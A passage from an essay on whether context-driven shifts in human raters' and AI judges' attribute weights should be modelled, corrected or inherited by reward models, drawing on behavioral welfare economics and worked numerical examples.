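Other people's opinions can also change a judge's score. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had judges rate the truthfulness of an answer from 1 to 5, with and without six other responses to the same question in the prompt. The six were either all correct or all wrong. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, six correct responses raised the odds that Mistral 7B would give the same answer a higher rating by an estimated factor of 1.9, and six wrong responses lowered them by the same factor. Ratings from Gemma, Llama, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini moved in the opposite direction, and Qwen's hardly moved.

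These judges were told to rate only factual quality, so a change in perceived accuracy is a more natural explanation than a change of weights. They were often unsure what was true. Without the correct answer in the prompt, four of the judges gave known correct answers an average of 3.91 and known wrong ones 2.32. When the prompt included the correct answer, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60. Guerra and colleagues didn't test whether the rated answer agreed with the six others, so their estimates also don't show whether a judge sided with the majority.

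### What would count as copying people?

An AI judge can agree with people on average without copying how their weights shift. Take the accurate answer A and the clear answer B from the first section, where the log odds of preferring one to the other are 10 times the difference in their totals. Suppose people give accuracy a weight of 0.5 when a form lists clarity first and 0.8 when it lists accuracy first, and half the forms use each order.

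| | Weight on accuracy, clarity listed first | Weight on accuracy, accuracy listed first | Picks A overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.5 | 0.8 | 54% |
| Judge that copies the shift | 0.5 | 0.8 | 54% |
| Judge with steady weights | 0.65 | 0.65 | 55% |
| Judge that shifts the opposite way | 0.8 | 0.5 | 54% |

The overall shares are almost identical. To tell the three judges apart, a researcher needs both people and judges to give verdicts and attribute judgments on the same pairs, using each form. A judge copies people if its weights move in the same direction as theirs, and by a similar amount, on the same attributes.

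None of the five studies in this section makes that comparison. Cao and colleagues have people and judges on the same pairs but don't change the context for the people. The other four change the context but have no human participants, and refer to earlier research on people instead. Those comparisons give a mixed picture:

| Change of context | AI models | People, in earlier research |
|---|---|---|
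| Outcomes judged together instead of singly | Ratings become nearly proportional to the amount | Attributes that are hard to judge alone count for more |
| Gains and losses compared directly | A tendency to rate gains more strongly mostly fades, and in one case reverses | Losses come to count for more than gains |
| Criteria or questions in a new order | Scores move by a few points | Answers to surveys change |
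| Other opinions visible | Judges move in opposite directions | A visible rating influences later ones |

The first row looks most like copying, but the similar results may have different causes. People may learn from a comparison what a normal value is, whereas a model given a list of amounts may spread its ratings across the scale. In the second row, comparison seems to create an imbalance in people and reduce one in models. Marks and Vollberg found the same bias towards gains in a model not trained on human feedback, and suggest that it may come from text, where positive words are more common than negative ones. If so, the model learned the bias from how people write about gains and losses, which differs from how they judge them.

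In the comparison described earlier, Bansal and colleagues collected both scores and choices from people and from an AI judge. The scores conflicted with the choices about as often for the judge as for the people. This shows that the two were similarly inconsistent, but not that they were inconsistent on the same pairs or that either changed its weights.

AI judges probably copy some human shifts and not others. Like a reward model, a judge trained on people's choices can learn only the shifts that correlate with something in its input, such as the length of the prompt. Adding AI judges to the earlier experiment with randomized headings would be an easy way to test this, since they could complete the same forms on the same pairs.

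## Which shifts should be modelled, corrected or passed on?

An AI judge that copied every shift in people's attention would predict their labels better, but it might be a worse guide to which answers are good. Developers can't tell a shift in attention from a difference in preference using labels alone, so they have to decide on other grounds whether to model a shift, correct it or pass it on. Welfare economists have the same difficulty because they usually judge whether people are better off by their choices, which can change with how a shop or survey presents the options.

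### The case for each treatment

Someone who wants accuracy in a medical answer and wit in a birthday toast has one coherent preference, because the request is part of what they are judging. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f): Choice with Frames*, make a similar point about a matchmaker who picks different men for different women. The woman's identity is relevant to the choice because each match is a different outcome. A reward model with fixed weights for accuracy and wit would treat such a rater as inconsistent and learn a compromise that suits neither request.

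But a developer could describe any shift as a coherent preference that depends on context. A rater who picks clearer answers late on Fridays, for example, could be said to prefer clarity at that time. Bernheim and Rangel (2008) point out in *Beyond Revealed Preference* that if every feature of a decision counted as a feature of the options, each option would occur in only one decision, and no choice could guide any other. Developers who model shifts therefore need to distinguish contexts that change what an answer is worth from those that only change what the rater picks.

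Correction suits contexts of the second kind. If a weight changes with the order of the headings, the change is an effect of the form and isn't evidence of what the rater wants. Deciding what the weight should have been is harder. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment in which students valued a coffee mug at $7.12 if they owned it and were selling it, and at $3.12 if they were choosing between the mug and money. The difference looks irrational, but that doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low. Similarly, if accuracy has a weight of 0.8 when a form lists it first and 0.5 when it comes second, neither weight is obviously the wrong one.

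A developer who corrects labels also replaces the raters' judgment with their own. Infante and colleagues note that this can easily pass for help. A parent who limits a child's chocolate knows that they are overruling a real desire, whereas a planner who calls a choice a mistake can claim to be serving the chooser's own preferences. A developer who passes the labels on unchanged avoids making that claim. Unchanged labels are also right for a judge that has to forecast behaviour. A judge that predicts votes on a website, for example, must reproduce any order effect the website produces.

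Inheriting these shifts isn't neutral, though, because somebody designed the form. Infante and colleagues discuss a well-known example by Thaler and Sunstein, in which a cafeteria's customers tend to take whatever food is most prominent, and the director has to put something at the front. Similarly, a developer who trains on labels from a form that lists accuracy first has favoured accuracy, perhaps without noticing.

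Some reasons for overruling raters have nothing to do with attention. The researchers who reversed LMArena votes for unsafe answers could defend this by citing the harm those answers might do to other people, even if the voters had read every word and meant their votes. A developer who overrules raters for that reason should say so rather than call their votes inattentive.

### Choices that hold in every frame

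Salant and Rubinstein write a choice problem as a pair (A, f). A is the set of options, and f is the frame, meaning anything observable that affects the choice but is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options. Frames include the order of names on a ballot and the number of options a person has the energy to consider.

In one of their models, a person ranks the options by preference but considers only the first n in a separate order of attention. An observer who doesn't know n can conclude that x beats y only if x is ahead in both orders. Swapping the orders wouldn't change the observer's conclusions, so the observer can't tell which order is preference and which is attention. An observer who knows n can tell, because a choice from a pair shows which option the person notices first if they consider only one, and which they prefer if they consider both.

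Raters overlook attributes of an answer more often than they overlook whole answers, so the model doesn't apply exactly to them. Still, it is a reason to keep a record of the form's version, the time spent and the position in the session. A developer who deletes these records before training may lose the only way to tell a shift in attention from a change in preference.

Bernheim and Rangel (2009) propose trusting the choices that hold in every frame. Under their rule, option x is better than y for a person who never picks y when x is available. Raters choose with some randomness, so for them "never" would have to become something like "less than half the time in each frame".

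Suppose the weight on accuracy is 0.5 on one form and 0.8 on another, and one answer leads by *a* on accuracy and trails by *c* on clarity. The more accurate answer wins on both forms if *c* is less than *a*, and the clearer one wins on both if *c* is more than 4*a*. If *c* is between *a* and 4*a*, the rule doesn't rank the two answers. The accurate answer A and the clear answer B from the first section fall in this gap, since *a* is 0.3 and *c* is 0.5. If the weight moved only between 0.6 and 0.65, the gap would shrink to values of *c* between 1.5*a* and about 1.86*a*. Bernheim and Rangel prove more generally that the rule approaches the standard one as the inconsistencies in people's choices become small.

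The rule counts anything a person picks from a set, in any frame, as an acceptable choice from that set. No other rule with this property settles more cases. The rule also can't rank x above y, y above z and z above x, but that guarantee requires knowing what people choose from larger sets as well as from pairs, and most feedback data contain only pairs.

It remains undecided what counts as a frame. Bernheim and Rangel suggest treating a condition as a frame if it changes when somebody else chooses on the person's behalf. The time of the choice is then a frame, while the colour of a car is part of the option. By this standard, the prompt is also part of the option, because a question about drug doses is still about drug doses when a reward model scores the answers. The headings and the rater's tiredness are frames. Bernheim and Rangel accept that other analysts may draw the line elsewhere,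 and *Decisions with Endogenous Frames* argues that frames can matter for welfare in themselves.

The other question is what to do with pairs on which the frames disagree. Bernheim and Rangel would discard a choice if evidence other than the choice itself shows that the person misunderstood the options. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know that traffic comes from the right, and this doesn't mean that they want to be hit. If a rater missed a planted error, that could serve as the evidence.

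Following the more frequent choice is less defensible. Bernheim and Rangel object that there are many ways to count frequency, and that people may understand their options best in a rare frame. The same objection applies to ordinary reward models, because training on pooled labels favours whichever frame produced the most labels.

### When no preference lies underneath

Infante and colleagues question whether there are underlying preferences for a correction to recover. They criticize "preference purification", in which economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited reasoning ability and perfect self-control. They argue that this treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that there is no psychological basis for believing such an agent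 exists. One of their examples is the salience theory described earlier, which treats a shopper's constant weights as the true ones and salience as a distortion.

Their argument uses a customer called Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner is Joe without any limits on attention, knowledge, reasoning or self-control. He knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. But there may be no correct way to weigh health against enjoyment. If his reasoning leaves the question open, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking whichever is at the front, so the display may still affect his choice even though his attention is perfect.

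If this is right, the deliberative reward may not always be a single number. After full deliberation, a rater might accept any weight on accuracy between 0.55 and 0.7. The ranking of answers A and B reverses at 0.625, so that pair would have no correct label, and a developer who claimed to have recovered one would be inventing it.

The objection is weaker when one option is plainly better. Infante and colleagues accept that a customer who pays more for identical electricity has made a mistake. A rater makes a similar mistake by preferring an answer padded with repetition, or a copy with an error planted in it, to the original. The objection therefore applies much more to correcting how raters weigh trade-offs, such as accuracy against clarity, than to correcting for flaws they missed.

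They also suggest a more modest practice, which they call regularization. A doctor treating an unconscious patient may have only the patient's inconsistent survey answers to go on. The doctor can fit a consistent model to those answers and use it to decide on treatment, without claiming that the patient actually held the preferences in the model. Averaging labels over randomly ordered headings is regularization in this sense. It produces usable scores, but the developer should present the average as a policy they chose rather than as a finding about what the labellers prefer.

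Bernheim (2021), in *In defense of behavioral welfare economics*, answers Sugden's criticisms, and *On the possibility of an anti-paternalist behavioural welfare economics* (2021) also argues that Bernheim and Rangel's framework survives them. *The econ within or the econ above* argues that purification can rest on structural rationality, roughly the requirement that a person's attitudes fit together, without assuming an inner agent. Sugden stands by his criticisms. Whichever side is right, "the rater was distracted" and "the rater has a hidden, consistent preference" are separate claims, and evidence for one isn't evidence for the other.

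### Should AI reason as its users do?

*We Need Practical AI Alignment Methods to Mirror Human Reasoning* (Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) argues that many people want AI to make decisions the way they would, especially when the stakes are high. This might seem to favour copying people's weights along with their shifts.

In one survey, 150 Americans answered questions about three imaginary AI systems of equal accuracy. One couldn't explain its decisions, one explained them truthfully but reasoned in an unfamiliar way, and one reasoned as "a thoughtful, informed person" would. About 87% could imagine preferring the third, but a statistically clear majority preferred it in only five of 16 specific uses, including medical allocation and bail decisions. The description of the third system was flattering, and the survey measured what people say about imaginary systems.

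Even taken at face value, the argument supports modelling shifts much more than passing them on. Its standard is how users would reason "given sufficient time and information", and one example is a doctor who wants an AI to decide as the doctor would when "calm and rested". Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues say that the system should reflect reasoning that users endorse, and they propose letting users flag habits that come from stress or fatigue. More than half of the participants also rated the correction of systematic errors or biases as essential or very desirable. A shift towards accuracy for medical questions fits this standard, but a shift caused by fatigue after forty comparisons in an afternoon does not.

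The paper also reports that many people interviewed about such decisions describe using rules with thresholds instead of weighted sums. A rater might reject any answer with a dangerous mistake and otherwise pick the clearer one. Weights fitted to that rater's labels would favour accuracy in a medical batch and clarity in a batch of toasts, although the rule never changed. Modelling the prompt would capture most of this difference, whereas correcting the weights towards an average would distort a stable rule.

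People may also accept a range of weights. Military medics report that they would delegate decisions to colleagues with a different tolerance for personal risk, as long as it lies within a professional range. But medics who ignore group membership are often unwilling to delegate to someone who favours their own group. Developers could similarly treat some weights as interchangeable and rule others out. This fits Infante and colleagues' doubts better than searching for one correct number.

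### Three tests

These arguments suggest three questions to ask about a shift.

**Is the model meant to predict people or to advise them?** A model that predicts people should keep the shifts that occur in the setting it predicts. If a model advises people, or is used to train one that does, its developers need a reason to keep the shifts. A developer may want both kinds of model. For example, a predictor that has learned that readers skip the ends of answers can help a chatbot put a safety warning first, while a corrected reward model makes sure the chatbot includes the warning.

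Whether to model a shift in attention depends partly on whether its context will recur when the model is used. Prompts recur, but rating forms and raters' work shifts mostly don't. If a model represents a context that won't recur, someone still has to specify which version of that context to assume when the model scores new answers.

**Would the rater endorse the shift on reflection?** Bernheim and Rangel raise the main objection to this test. Reflection produces one more choice, made in its own frame, and nothing in the choices themselves shows that it deserves more authority than the others. Infante and colleagues make a similar point about the statistician Leonard Savage, who found that his own choices between gambles violated his theory. He redescribed the gambles as numbered lottery tickets, changed one choice and felt that he had corrected an error. Reflection had led him to a view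 he could accept, but different reflections might have led him to a different view.

In this test, it is safer to ask raters about the cause of a shift than about the pair of responses. A rater may not know whether A or B is better but still be certain that the order of the headings shouldn't decide it. The question should also be concrete. In PRISM, people who asked for shorter answers tended to have a lower weight on length, but Chen and colleagues found that the relative priority people gave to broad attributes, such as factuality and creativity, did not predict that weight.

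When the answers are uncertain, the costs matter. If q is the chance that a shift is justified, a developer should correct it when

(1 − q) × cost of inheriting wrongly > q × cost of correcting wrongly

If passing on an unjustified shift does three times as much harm as correcting a justified one, correction is worthwhile whenever the chance that the shift is unjustified exceeds 25%. For reward models, passing on an unjustified shift is often the more harmful error, because later training pushes towards answers that the reward model overrates.

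### Four cases

The table applies the tests to models that advise people. The entries are judgments, and no study has asked raters about these shifts directly.

| Shift | Would raters endorse it? | Will the context recur? | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length counts for more after a longer prompt | Probably in part | Yes | Model it, but remove any liking for padding |
| Weights follow the order of answers or headings | Almost certainly not | Rarely | Correct it by randomizing |
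| Weights change as raters tire | Not if tiredness is the cause | Not in the same form | Find the cause, then correct |
| Weights differ between joint and separate evaluation | Unclear | Separate evaluation usually will | Choose the format for each attribute |

If raters are right to reward length more after a longer prompt, correcting for this would leave detailed questions with thin answers. If they are wrong, failing to correct for it would reward padding. A user can ask for more after a thin answer but can't get back the time spent reading a padded one, which favours some correction. For a question about drug interactions, a missing detail could be dangerous, which favours keeping the raters' preference for length.

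A developer can keep part of the rise. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the rise is justified, and that an error twice as large is four times as bad. The best choice is then to keep 70% of the 1.38-point rise found in PRISM, or 0.97 points. The expected squared error is 0.40, compared with 0.57 for keeping the whole rise and 1.33 for removing it. The 70% is a guess, but a developer could use the padding experiment described earlier to estimate it.

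**Order of presentation.** Correcting for order does little harm even if the correction is mistaken. Randomizing the order of two answers takes almost no effort and loses information only if the order meant something, for example if the second answer was a revision of the first. The order of headings can also carry meaning, since a company may have listed accuracy first to signal that it matters most. In that case, the company should state the priority in the instructions and still randomize the headings.

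Passing on a shift that should have been corrected can badly distort the reward model. Suppose a company always shows its newest model's answer first, and raters lean towards the first answer by 1 in log odds. The new model then wins 73% of comparisons between equally good answers, and the reward model learns to score that model's style more highly.

Keswani and colleagues distinguish legitimate changes of mind, such as those that come with experience, from arbitrary ones caused by fatigue or wandering attention. In their kidney study, some weights narrowed to fewer features. If fatigue was the cause, the early labels are the ones to trust, but if people were working out what they cared about, the later ones are. Sessions were up to three days apart, so ordinary tiredness could have worn off in between, though boredom with the task might not have.

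Suppose the last quarter of labels come from tired raters, who pick the better answer 38% of the time, while rested raters pick it 67% of the time. Passing on all the labels uncorrected shrinks the better answer's lead from 0.70 to about 0.39 in log odds. If tiredness had no effect, dropping the late labels would increase the random error by only about 15%. But if the raters had been improving with practice, dropping those labels would remove the best quarter of the data.

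A simple way to tell fatigue from learning is to show raters some of their late pairs again on another morning, when they are rested. Fatigue probably caused the shift if they return to their early way of judging, and learning probably did if they stand by their late labels. Planting errors in the answers would also help, because raters who start missing them late in the day are no longer taking in the answers. Response times are a poor substitute for these checks. In the kidney study, people's answers were less stable when they took longer on average, which suggests that slowness can reflect a hard choice as well as a careful one.

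The fact that users also get tired doesn't justify training a model to copy tired raters' choices. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment in which workers chose snacks for delivery a week later. Regardless of the delivery time, they picked unhealthy snacks more often if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier. A tired rater may likewise choose an answer that suits their own state, even though it is meant for someone else at another time. If tired users need shorter answers, the model should learn that from what those users ask for.

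**Joint and separate evaluation.** This is the hardest case, because neither format is a distortion of the other. Separate ratings match the way most people use chatbots, so they are better for predicting satisfaction. But a missing warning can hurt a user who never notices that it is missing. Bernheim and Rangel consider giving priority to simple choices between two options if people process information more completely when making them. Side-by-side comparison probably meets that condition for completeness and accuracy. For length or polish, Sunstein's concern about differences that users would never notice matters more.

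The harm from a wrong choice depends on the attribute. If a developer wrongly corrects towards side-by-side judgments, the model learns to optimise for trivial differences, which wastes effort and may make answers longer. If the developer wrongly passes on separate ratings, the model learns that omissions carry no penalty. The second error is much worse for medical or legal questions, so developers should use side-by-side labels to judge completeness and accuracy there. Guests hear a birthday toast only once and have nothing to compare it to, so separate ratings are the better guide for toasts.
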